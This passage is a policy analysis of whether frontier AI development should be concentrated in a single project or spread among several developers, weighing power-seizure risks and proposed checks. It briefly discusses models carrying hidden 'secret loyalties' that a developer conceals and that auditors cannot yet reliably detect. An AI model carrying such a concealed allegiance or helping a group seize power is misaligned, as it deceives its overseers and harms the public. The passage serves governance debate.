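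The danger remains even when developers compete. Katzke and Futerman warn that one developer could win the race outright and end up in the same position. Rival companies could also each sell obedient systems to the same government. Amodei also fears "a surprise seizure of power" and wants courts and legislatures to oversee autonomous weapons. He has a reason to stress the danger of a single public project, because his company would lose its independence to it, but the argument does not depend on his motives.

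The best reply to the objection is that a project's founders can design checks into it. Davidson and colleagues propose several themselves. Developers could train models to refuse to help anyone seize power, including the developers' own executives. Outside auditors could search the models for secret loyalties. Legislatures, courts and other independent bodies could have AI as capable as the government's, and armed forces could buy from more than one supplier. An international project might be easier to check than a national one, because its members would watch each other.

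These checks are plausible, but most need somebody outside the project who can understand its systems and has the power to object. Auditors already struggle to get independent access while several companies compete. In a single project, they would depend on one group of leaders for access and could not compare its models with anyone else's. Employees who disagreed would have no rival to join. Nobody yet has a reliable method for finding a secret loyalty that a skilled developer has tried to hide in a model.

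Governments therefore face a trade-off. With many developers, each has less reason to invest in safety, and a single careless one can endanger everybody. With very few, customers, employees and governments can no longer turn to someone else. According to CNAS, a dominant supplier could become too big to fail and hard for governments to control, while a market split among many suppliers would make it harder to limit access to dangerous systems and agree on good practice.

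No one knows how many developers would be best, and the number matters less if the rules are good. If three or four companies all had to wait for the same independent tests, they would have less reason to rush than they do now, and each would still have competitors able to examine its claims. Hadshar and Davidson, in *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024), lean against merging the Western developers into one. They think a merger would clearly concentrate power, but they are unsure how it would affect the race, since it might intensify competition with China.

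Concentration is also a harder mistake to correct than competition. A government that licenses four developers can still merge them later if competition proves too dangerous. But a single project would have all the best models and most of the researchers who understood them. The government would also rely on it for defence, and officials who wanted to break it up might need its help.
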